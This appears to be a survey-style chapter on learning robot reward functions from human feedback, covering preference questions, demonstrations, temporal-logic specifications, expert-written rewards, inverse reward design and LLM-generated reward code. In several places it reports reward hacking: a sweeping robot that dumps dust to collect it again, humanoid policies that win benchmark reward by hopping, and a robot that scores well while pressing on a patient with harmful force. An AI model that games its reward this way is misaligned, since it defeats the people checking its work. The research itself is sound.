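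Ten students then trained a simulated car with 20 questions of each type and judged the results in ten new traffic situations. They chose the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the extra answers carry useful information, although the comparison favours feature questions because each one collects two answers. Feature questions also depend on the robot using features that people can understand, and a person who objects to something that isn't on the list can't pick it.

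### Treating what people leave unsaid as irrelevant

Someone who explains a choice by mentioning the laptop may also be implying that the features they didn't mention mattered less. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They ask people which of two examples is better overall, which is better on each feature, and, in their own words, which features mattered to the choice.

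The answers about individual features enter the training directly. Peng and colleagues assume that each feature contributes its own part of the reward and apply the Bradley-Terry model to each part as well as to the whole. The training loss is a weighted average of the two:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{examples}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{features}}$$

They found that λ = 0.5 worked best. The method uses the description in words to create new training data. For every feature the person didn't mention, it swaps the values between the two examples and assumes that the preference stays the same.

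In the coffee example, suppose the person prefers B to A and mentions only the laptop. The method swaps the lengths to create a short path far from the laptop and a long path close to it, then records a preference for the short one. Someone who likes long paths would make that choice only 10% of the time, so the invented comparison is strong evidence against the explanation that the person chose B for its length. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons.

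Some of those comparisons may be false. Suppose the person chooses a path with length 1.0 and closeness 0.2 over one with length 2.0 and closeness 0.3, and explains only that the chosen path stays further from the laptop. With the original weights of −1 and −4, the main reason was actually the shorter length. Once the two lengths are swapped, the person would prefer the path that the method records as rejected. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only values that appear in the pair, rather than assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters. Some risk remains because people often leave out what seems too obvious to say.

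They tested the method on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, not on a robot. In simulations with mushrooms that had six features, the full method needed fewer examples than comparisons alone to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. For the flights, they took descriptions that people had written for an earlier study, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", and used the language model GPT-4 to identify which features each one mentioned. The method still did better than comparisons alone with these descriptions.

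They then recruited 36 people online, 12 for each type of question, and the full method again learned best. People who answered all three kinds of question did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration, or take significantly longer, than people who only compared mushrooms. This doesn't establish that the extra questions add no effort, because the group that answered about individual features without giving a description found the task harder and slower, even though it had less to do. With 12 people in each group, differences between the people could explain that result. Participants also used a reward function that the researchers gave them and taught them to calculate, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can explain their own preferences.

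### A separate choice for each quality

Robot tasks that last several minutes pose a further problem, because one attempt can be better than another in some ways and worse in others. Torne and colleagues describe a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic. In another it correctly uses the spatula but drops the toast. An annotator asked which attempt was better overall could reasonably choose either, and the robot can't infer the reason from that choice.

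In their method, Freeform Preference Learning, the annotator watches videos of two complete attempts side by side and chooses a winner on each of several qualities, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness. The annotator can name these qualities in everyday language. A single reward model, built on a pretrained vision-language model, receives the video together with the name of a quality and returns a score for that quality. Its training loss adds up a Bradley-Terry term for each quality l that the annotator judged:

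$$L = -\sum_{l} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{winner on } l \,\mid\, l) - r(\text{loser on } l \,\mid\, l))}}$$

Because the qualities are written as text, the model can treat "speed" and "fast" as related, even if different annotators used them. The method never combines the scores into one reward. The robot learns which actions go with which scores, and at run time someone gives it an instruction such as "put the toast in the plate" and the scores to aim for. In terms of the weighted sum, annotators supply the features and their direction, and whoever sets the target scores decides how to trade the features off against each other.

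Torne and colleagues compared success rates on four tasks with a real robot arm, using 20 attempts per method on each task. One baseline copied the original demonstrations plus the robot's own successful attempts. Another used one overall preference per pair, with enough extra pairs to match the number of individual answers, except on the shorts task, where collecting that many would have taken too long.

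| Task | Copying successes | One overall preference | One preference per quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Plating toast | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Folding shorts | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | **0.37** | **0.34** | **0.75** |

The cube task suits the new method unusually well, because a single overall preference can't express a request for one of three bowls. Without that task, the new method still averages 0.73, compared with 0.39 for a single overall preference and 0.40 for copying. In one of the simulated tasks, moving two objects into boxes, the new method scored 0.84 and a single preference scored 0.79, a difference too small to be sure of.

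Another simulation tested whether a robot could combine qualities that never appeared together in its demonstrations. The demonstrations showed a nut going quickly onto the left peg but only slowly onto the right one. The robot trained on separate qualities reached the right peg in about a third less time than the one trained on overall preferences.

The results support asking about separate qualities more strongly than they support letting people name them. The researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance for three of the four real tasks, and annotators named their own only for the toast task. They used 41 different labels across 295 pairs of attempts, which suggests that a fixed list would have missed some of what they noticed. Each answer about a quality took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because annotators gave several answers per viewing of the videos. Other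 researchers in 2026 have attached causal reasons to preferences, or asked about features that earlier feedback neglected.

### Starting with a demonstration

Demonstrations and preferences have different strengths, so Bıyık and colleagues combined them in a 2020 method called DemPref. The method first forms a rough belief about the weights from one or more demonstrations. It uses the noisily rational model for this step, with a very low β of 0.02 because people demonstrate imprecisely. It then refines the belief with preference questions.

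The reason for starting with demonstrations is that a demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but a robot that has already seen one can ask better questions. Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as ending with them. The argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it seems to need the assumption that choosing the best question at each step gives the best series, a guarantee they withdrew in the same paper.

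In simulations, one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 questions. After one demonstration and ten questions, the robot had estimated the weights as well as it did after 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 with a Fetch arm. With the Fetch arm, though, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, because good demonstrations were hard to produce and several poor ones made it confident in the wrong weights.

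How much a robot can learn from a type of feedback depends on how well people can give it and on what the robot already knows, as in the comparisons by Larian and colleagues and by Ghosal and colleagues. It would therefore be misleading to treat one demonstration as always equivalent to a fixed number of preferences.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They used either five demonstrations, or one demonstration and 15 questions. Steering the arm from a keyboard was difficult, and one participant said, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". Participants thought the robot that had asked questions did the task better, and more of them would choose that system again, but they did not rate it as easier to use. One participant found the questions hard to understand. They were chosen by volume removal, which tends to produce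 options that look alike.

### Total reward or regret?

The formulas so far assume that people prefer whichever behaviour collects more reward. This is plausible for two complete deliveries, but less so for the short segments that annotators often compare, because a segment can end just before something important happens. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. In one segment the car hasn't hit the wall yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other it swerves away from an imminent crash and scrapes the wall, so it loses a little reward. The first segment therefore has the higher total, even though the car is about to crash.

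Knox and colleagues call this sum the *partial return* and propose that people instead judge by *regret*, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best that the robot could have done. When actions have predictable outcomes, the regret of a segment σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given state. The probability of choosing a segment has the same form as before, with negative regret in place of reward.

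Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it delivers the coffee, and is four steps from the person. In the first segment it takes two steps towards them, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so a model based on total reward predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first segment ends two steps from the person, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second ends six steps away, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what they would do.

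Misreading such answers can change what the robot does. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited answers reveal a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The answers may not reveal one if people judge by partial return. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1. Two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the change, but the robot now earns the most reward by never delivering the coffee. Researchers often avoid this problem by making every attempt last equally long.

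Chance causes another difficulty. Suppose a risky shortcut gains 11 half the time and loses 10 half the time, while the safe route always yields 0. The shortcut is worth taking on average, but it wouldn't be if the gain were 9. In both cases, a person who judges only by outcomes, without error, ranks the shortcut above the safe route when it succeeds and below it when it fails, so the robot can't learn from these rankings whether the shortcut is worth taking.

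To test whether people actually think in terms of regret, Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a simulated delivery vehicle on a grid of roads. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the robot trained with it behaved more in line with the true reward. This setting was favourable because anyone can see the best route on a grid. The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues accept is less likely where people lack expertise. For example, someone who has never seen a robot arm plan a path may not know whether a strange detour was a mistake.

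*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the robot assumes they judge by total reward (partial return), as much of the field does. The robot then learns something closer to a score for how much worse each action is than the best available one, and treats that score as the reward. Researchers still have reasons to assume partial return. A robot that assumes regret has to estimate the best achievable behaviour again each time it revises its reward function. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that regret has fitted human preferences better, but says that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler and has more research behind it.

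The two models agree when both trajectories begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Showing people complete attempts from the same starting point therefore removes much of the disagreement, but makes each question slower to answer. Another option is to use training or the wording of the question to influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes, which Knox and colleagues suspect is possible.

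## Writing the task down as reward functions and logical rules

People who answer a robot's questions can't easily see what it has learned from their answers. Everyone can read the rule in a specification, so it is easier to dispute than the weights of a neural network. If an engineer writes that the cup must stay at least 30 cm from the laptop, the laptop's owner can object that 30 cm is too close, and the engineer can change the number before the arm moves.

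A written rule can also forbid a behavior. Learning that someone prefers path B makes a robot less likely to take path A, but doesn't rule A out. A robot with a rule can check a planned path against it and not start if the path breaks it. Engineers use formal requirements to test a system before deployment and to monitor it afterwards, as *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) explains that an algorithm can also search for simulated runs that break a rule.

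### The same task as a reward and as a formula

Suppose an engineer wants the robot to keep the cup upright and bring it to the table. One way to write this is as a weighted reward, in which arrival is 1 if the cup reaches the table and 0 otherwise:

$$R(\tau) = 10 \cdot \text{arrival} - 1 \cdot \text{length} - 2 \cdot \text{tilt}$$

Another is a formula in *signal temporal logic*, a language for rules about quantities that change over time. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually", each within a stated number of seconds, and ∧ means "and":

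$$G_{[0,30]}(\text{tilt} < 10^\circ) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(\text{cup at table})$$

A trip either satisfies the formula or violates it. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) also defines a *robustness* score, which measures by how much. For an "always" rule, the score is the margin at the worst moment. If the cup must always stay within 10° of upright, a trip whose largest tilt is 7° scores 3°, and one whose largest tilt is 12° scores −2°. For an "eventually" rule, the score is the margin at the best moment.

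The reward function and the logical formula can give different results for the same trips. Suppose one trip tilts the cup by 3° at each of ten steps, while another holds it level for nine steps and tips it by 30° at the tenth. Both have the same total tilt, so if they are equally long, they earn the same reward, although only the second is likely to spill the coffee. The formula accepts the first trip and rejects the second. The engineer could repair the reward by penalising only tilt above 10°, but the robot could still trade tilt for a shorter trip. With weights of −1 on length and −2 on tilt, it will accept half a unit of tilt whenever that saves more than one unit of length.

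The formula has the opposite weakness. Paths A and B both keep the cup level and reach the table, so both satisfy the formula and the robot has no reason to choose B. Adding "always stay 30 cm from the laptop" rules out A. But if the table is so crowded that every path comes closer than that, no path satisfies the formula. Robustness can rank the near misses, but only after someone decides how many degrees of tilt are as bad as being a centimetre too close to the laptop, which means choosing weights again.

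Rewards for individual steps also have trouble capturing order. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that not every measure of success can be written as rewards of this kind. For example, a robot that must rinse its gripper before touching the cup may be in the same position whether or not it has rinsed. Temporal logic can express this rule with its "until" operator, as in "don't touch the cup until the gripper has been in the sink." To express the rule as a reward, the designer has to add a record of the rinsing to the robot's state.

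### Experts writing rewards

Booth and colleagues tested whether experts could write a correct reward for a task much simpler than carrying coffee. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Thirty people from four US research universities took part. Most were PhD students, and all had used, researched or studied reinforcement learning. They had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

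One correct reward function gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties for other things. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final reward functions led to the right behaviour. Only 14 did so in every layout, so 16 of the 30 experts (53%) had written down the wrong task.

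One participant chose these numbers.

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The best behaviour under this reward is to stay at the water and drink, which earns 0.3 per step. An agent that leaves to eat becomes thirsty after about ten steps on average, and then loses 1 on every step back. With the food nine steps away, it spends most of those ten steps walking, and the trips earn slightly less than zero on average. The participant had ranked the states from worst to best without considering how the rewards would add up. Most of the others did the same, with 83% reasoning about how good each state was and only 30% mentioning accumulation.

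Experts also fitted their reward functions to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had abandoned an earlier version that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is demanding because participants had tuned their final choice for their own algorithm and settings. But simulations with 5,196 reward functions support the finding. When the simulations changed how heavily the agent discounted future rewards, the new ranking of the reward functions had almost no correlation with the old one.

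Trial and error is also common outside this artificial grid. In a separate survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had used it to design their latest reward function.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published reward functions have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

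A reward function can pass that check and still be reckless. Suppose a car on a 10 km trip earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 20 for a crash. Staying parked scores 0, a crash halfway scores 5 − 20 = −15, and a completed trip scores 10. The car gains nothing by driving when its chance p of completing the trip satisfies

$$0 = 10p - 15(1 - p)$$

which gives p = 0.6. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than 40% of its trips, or less than once every 20 km.

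Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published reward functions and compared the results with American accident statistics. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The most cautious would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

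Knox and colleagues object to presenting a small crash penalty as a description of good driving. Researchers might argue that a large penalty would teach a car never to move, because it crashes often when it starts learning. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

Their review partly supports using specifications, because they found these faults with arithmetic, without training a car. But only one of the ten papers described the problem completely enough, and the reviewers had to write to the authors about the other nine. All eight teams that explained how they arrived at their reward function had used trial and error. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, cite the difficulty of writing such trade-offs by hand as a reason to learn rewards from human feedback.

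### Specifications by people without training

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well ordinary users specify a robot's behaviour. Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they specified the behaviour once as a goal, by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by filling in a table of scores for facts and actions. They got 18% of the goals and 47% of the rewards right.

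Most of the mistakes with goals came from listing intermediate steps. For instance, a participant might tick "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. Participants were describing a procedure, but a goal describes only the final state. Temporal logic can express a procedure, with formulas such as "eventually hold the suitcase, and after that eventually put it down". When the researchers changed the videos to show which facts stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right.

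Participants still preferred goals. Writing a reward took them 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal, and they rated it as more work. They were also more likely to write too much than too little. This is encouraging, but they had few opportunities to forget a requirement because they were copying a behaviour they had just watched, using a list of six or seven facts that the researchers had already chosen.

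Another 15 people read a finished specification and tried to pick the matching video from three. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. This suggests that people can understand a short specification, at least when they are given behaviours to compare it with.

### Can people tell what a formula permits?

A safety check is harder for a reader than picking a video, because the reader must consider every behaviour that the rule allows. The coffee formula, for example, requires the cup to reach the table at some moment within 30 seconds, so a robot could satisfy it by touching the cup to the table and then carrying it away. To require the cup to stay, the engineer would have to write "eventually always at the table".

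*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people notice such gaps. Each of 62 adults, including some from formal methods research groups, saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each situation came with a specification in signal temporal logic, and participants had to say whether every plan that satisfies it wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it.

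Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for random guessing. They usually recognized sound specifications but were wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous error for anyone checking a robot. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

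The 13 participants who knew formal methods well scored only somewhat better, and they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants preferred the formulas rewritten in indented English, but this didn't significantly improve their accuracy, so the symbols aren't the main source of difficulty.

All the participants were new to this kind of check, and a professional who had practised it might do much better. But Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such formulas are easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

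They also reanalysed data from an earlier study in which people judged whether one particular run satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, though they had only two options and all had some training in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) relies on this easier kind of judgement. The user labels example runs as acceptable or not, and answers questions in ordinary language when they can, instead of writing a formula. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, and the method can start from millions of candidates. Specifying a task this way is much like choosing between behaviours, except that the result is still a formula that someone can check.

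### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accept that designers will leave things out, and propose that the robot should trust a written reward only in the situations its designer had in mind. Jeon and colleagues later included the idea in their general formula.

Let θ̃ be the weights the designer wrote and θ the weights they really want satisfied. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed θ̃, and calls the average feature totals of that behaviour φ̃. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there, so its belief about the true weights becomes

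$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, \theta \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(\theta)}\, P(\theta)$$

Z(θ) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. This takes a lot of computation because each reward requires solving a new planning problem. One approximation is to proceed as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that θ̃ produces, and then apply the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues.

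In their main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The training map contains only these three things, but the robot later encounters lava. Because no behaviour on the training map involves lava, the lava weight is always multiplied by zero there and has no effect. The written reward therefore contains no information about lava, and a robot that treats the missing weight as evidence that lava is harmless is making an unsupported assumption.

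Suppose the robot has ten moves and, after each one, collects the reward of the cell it is on. It can cross three cells of lava and spend the other seven moves on the target, or detour over six cells of dirt and spend four moves on the target. It assigns equal probability to lava weights of −1, 0 and +1.

| | Lava = −1 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
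| Around on dirt | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A robot that is uncertain about the true reward still drives into the lava if it maximises the average reward across the possibilities, just as it would if it took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the path whose worst-case reward is highest, which is the detour.

This caution can also make the robot miss a reward. In the last column of possible weights, the unfamiliar terrain is gold worth +1 per cell, but the robot would still take the same detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the robot ask the designer instead.

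In simulations, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The robot using inverse reward design did worse because it had to reason from the labels instead of the raw measurements, which made it harder to work out which rewards fitted the designer's and how uncertain to be about them. The designers in these tests were all simulated, so the results are weak evidence about the mistakes that people make.

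Booth and colleagues' study fills part of that gap. Far more of their experts wrote a reward that worked in the easy layouts than one that worked everywhere, as inverse reward design assumes. But five of the thirty experts wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts. A robot that assumes the reward is correct in those layouts would treat these experts' mistakes as evidence of what they wanted.

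Later methods try to get better evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has people write a separate reward for each environment and combines them, so nobody has to find one set of weights that works everywhere. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments where the current reward might misfire and shows them to the designer, who was again simulated. The most useful environments didn't always look difficult. In one case, the reward caused a crash on a road with only two other cars.

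### Reward code from language models

A person can now describe a task in ordinary language and have a language model write the reward function. Later systems have followed the method of Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024. In Eureka, a language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions in Python. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one. Eureka keeps the reward function that produced the best policy, gives the language model a summary of the training and asks it for an improved version. Eureka's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026).

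*No Free Checker* (2026) points out that Eureka ranks its candidate reward functions by the simulator's own measure of success. This ranking checks the code against the task only if someone has already written that measure correctly, and a person asking a robot for coffee in their kitchen has no such measure.

Other checks catch fewer mistakes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three requirements for generated rewards: the code must compile, run and reflect what the person meant. The unit tests in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) cover the first two, by confirming that the code runs and returns output of the right shape and type. *RF-Agent* (2026) has the model summarise its finished code again, because the code can differ from the idea it was meant to implement. A reward function that ignores the laptop would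 pass both checks. Language models can also translate requirements into temporal logic, but they make mistakes, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau* warns that a person must supervise the translation. Supervising it would take the skill that most of Siu and colleagues' participants lacked.

People could judge the robot's behaviour instead of the code. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of six methods for generating rewards, two of the paper's authors watched videos of the resulting policies and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 for simulated care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

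Some of the disagreement came from flaws in the benchmark. Nine humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the available reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies scored about as well by hopping backwards and rocking on the spot. In the care tasks, some of the disagreement also came from the videos, because contact force is hard to see in them. One robot scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters is a very small sample, though the force figure doesn't depend on their ratings.

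*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a way to check a reward function without reading code or trusting a benchmark. A person ranks some behaviours, and a metric measures how well the reward function's ranking agrees with theirs. This would have exposed the driving rewards that scored a crash above a parked car. But the check relies on the person ranking the behaviours correctly, and someone who had seen only the video of the scratching robot might well have ranked that behaviour first.

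## Teaching the features before the task

An engineer writing a reward function can only put weights on features that the robot already has. Demonstrations and preferences have the same limit. If a robot has no feature for the laptop and a person prefers path B, the robot can conclude that the person likes long paths. Supporters of the fourth view want people to teach the robot the features first and the task afterwards.

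Bobu and colleagues made the general case for teaching features before the task in a 2024 survey of more than 100 papers on how robots represent tasks. Psychological research suggests that people focus on the few aspects of a scene that matter for their task and often ignore the rest. Their demonstrations, corrections and choices depend on those aspects, but the robot interprets this feedback using its own features. If the two sets of features differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward, and Bobu and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect them to match on their own.

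A neural network could in principle learn the right features from demonstrations of the task, without anyone teaching them separately. In practice, according to the survey, a robot that learns directly from high-dimensional observations such as camera images can need thousands of demonstrations for each task. A task has far fewer features than situations in which it might arise, and the robot can reuse a feature in other tasks, so Bobu and colleagues expect feedback about features to need less human input overall. Researchers who prefer to learn from raw data dispute this.

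### Four requirements and one score

The survey sets four requirements for a robot's features. They should cover everything the person cares about. A sweeping robot whose only feature is the amount of dust it collects can score well by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again. The features should also leave out whatever the person doesn't care about, because the robot may learn *spurious correlations* from them, which are links to good behaviour that hold only in the training data. If a blue mug stood on the table in every good demonstration, a robot with a colour feature might learn to look for blue mugs. Teaching the features should take as little of people's time and effort as possible. People should also be able to understand the features, so they can check what the robot has learned.

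Bobu and colleagues turn the first three requirements into a score for how well the robot's features φ_R match the person's features φ_H:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \big\| F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \big\|^2 - \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

Here s is a sequence of states, o_R is what the robot's sensors record of it, and o_H is what the person perceives. The robot computes its feature values φ_R(o_R) from its own observations, and the person's feature values are φ_H(o_H). The matrix F translates the robot's values into estimates of the person's. The *recovery error* is the sum, over all sequences, of the squared differences between these estimates and the person's values. The minimum means the score uses the best translation available. In the last term, dim(Φ_R) is the number of features the robot has, and λ is the penalty for each one. The best possible scores are close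 to zero.

F may only take weighted sums because of the third requirement, ease of teaching. A robot can learn a weighted sum from fewer labelled examples than a complicated function would need. But this restriction can cause a recovery error even when the robot has all the information. Suppose the person cares only about how far the cup is inside a 30 cm radius around the laptop, and the robot has a feature for the distance between them. At distances of 10, 30 and 50 cm, the person's feature is 20, 0 and 0, and no multiple of the distance gives those three numbers. Camera images have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they contain the laptop's position but no weighted sum of pixels will reliably extract it.

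The formula leaves out the requirement that people understand the features. Bobu and colleagues argue that a good translation meets this requirement with almost no extra work, since the robot can show people examples labelled with its estimates of their features.

Suppose a person cares about how tilted the cup is and how close it is to the laptop, and a robot without the laptop feature has a recovery error of 10.

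| Robot's features | Recovery error | Number of features | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt only | 10 | 1 | −10.5 | −10.0001 |
| Tilt and closeness | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.0002 |
| Both, plus twenty irrelevant features | 0 | 22 | −11 | −0.0022 |

With a penalty λ of 0.5, the robot with twenty irrelevant features scores slightly worse than the robot that lacks the laptop feature, even though only the second robot cannot learn to protect the laptop. With a penalty of 0.0001, which Bobu and colleagues used in their comparisons, having too many features hardly affects the score. The designer's choice of λ therefore determines which fault counts as worse. Units also affect the score, because measuring closeness in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared error by 10,000.

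A more basic difficulty is that nobody can read a person's features directly. Researchers can calculate the score when they choose the "true" features themselves, but Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical way to maximise it for a real person. They offer the score as a standard for comparing methods.

### Guiding the robot along a feature

In 2021 Bobu, Wiggert, Tomlin and Dragan introduced Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which lets a person teach a robot one feature at a time. When the person's corrections don't fit anything the robot can represent, the robot asks for a *feature trace*, a movement from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, for instance, the person could start with the cup directly above the laptop and guide the arm to the far side of the table. The scene-editing method FERRET also learns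 from feature traces.

Bobu, in *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, gives the rule that the robot learns from. A neural network φ takes in a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its output must never rise along the trace:

$$\phi(s_i) \ge \phi(s_j) \quad \text{for every } i < j$$

A trace of 20 states contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ordered pairs, and each pair is a training example. The person provides all of them with a single movement, whereas collecting 190 preferences would take 190 questions.

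The 190 pairs aren't independent, however, because the 19 comparisons between neighbouring states in the ordering imply all the others. Even so, 20 states can be ordered in so many ways that one ordering can convey up to about 61 bits, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two paths.

A trace orders the states by feature value but doesn't show how far apart the values are. If a feature takes the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 along a trace, its square takes the values 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which are in the same order. So the robot learns which states count as closer to the laptop, but not how sharply the feature should fall off with distance. The weight it learns later determines whether closeness is good or bad and how much it matters, but can't correct the feature's shape. One trace also covers only one line through the space around the laptop, so people need to provide several from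 different directions.

Bobu reports that learning features one at a time led to rewards that generalised better than those of a deep network trained directly on demonstrations. We would expect this if separate teaching protects the robot from spurious correlations. A trace in which the cup moves away from the laptop contains no information about whether a delivery was good, so it gives the robot no basis for linking good deliveries with whatever else was on the table. But Ngui and colleagues later found that the robot can still attach the feature to the wrong object when a harmless cup stands beside the laptop.

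### Asking which behaviours are alike

To give a trace, people have to know which feature is missing and how to move the arm to show it. In Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL), a 2023 method by Bobu, Liu and colleagues, they only have to judge which behaviours are similar. The method assumes that two deliveries will seem alike if they match on everything that matters.

Suppose the robot passes far to the left of the laptop on one delivery, far to the right on another, and directly over it on a third. In terms of joint angles, the third might be the closest to the first. Someone worried about the laptop would instead say that the first two are alike. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, write a judgement of this kind as a condition on three behaviours i, j and k:

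$$d\big(\phi(i), \phi(j)\big) < d\big(\phi(i), \phi(k)\big)$$

The distance d measures how different two behaviours are in terms of the features φ. The robot adjusts its network until the distances match the person's judgements. The result is an *embedding*, a short list of unnamed numbers. People who disagree about which deliveries are good may still agree about which are alike, so the robot could use the same embedding to learn different people's preferences. But it can't tell anyone what a particular number means, such as closeness to the laptop. The survey says that such embeddings may make sense to the system's designer, which is a weaker claim than it makes for named features.

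Bobu and colleagues recalculated the SIRL results with their own score, for a robot arm task with four true features. The embedding trained on people's similarity judgements matched the true features better than raw observations did, and better than an embedding from an autoencoder, a network that learns without human input by compressing and reconstructing observations. The autoencoder did no better than raw observations, or slightly worse, though it had done better in a simpler grid world. The human-trained embedding also scored poorly when it had too few judgements to learn from, so although each judgement is easy to give, a robot needs more than a handful.

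### Using preferences to tune what a robot sees

A robot with a camera usually starts with a vision model that other researchers have trained on a large collection of images. The model can already pick out shapes, colours, hands and many other features, but it hasn't been trained on what a particular person cares about. Designers often adapt it by training it on a substitute task, such as predicting the next image or lining up the stages of different videos. Tian and colleagues object that these tasks leave the person out. For example, a model that has learned to recognise progress towards a clean countertop may give a high reward to a robot that drags food scraps past an expensive espresso machine.

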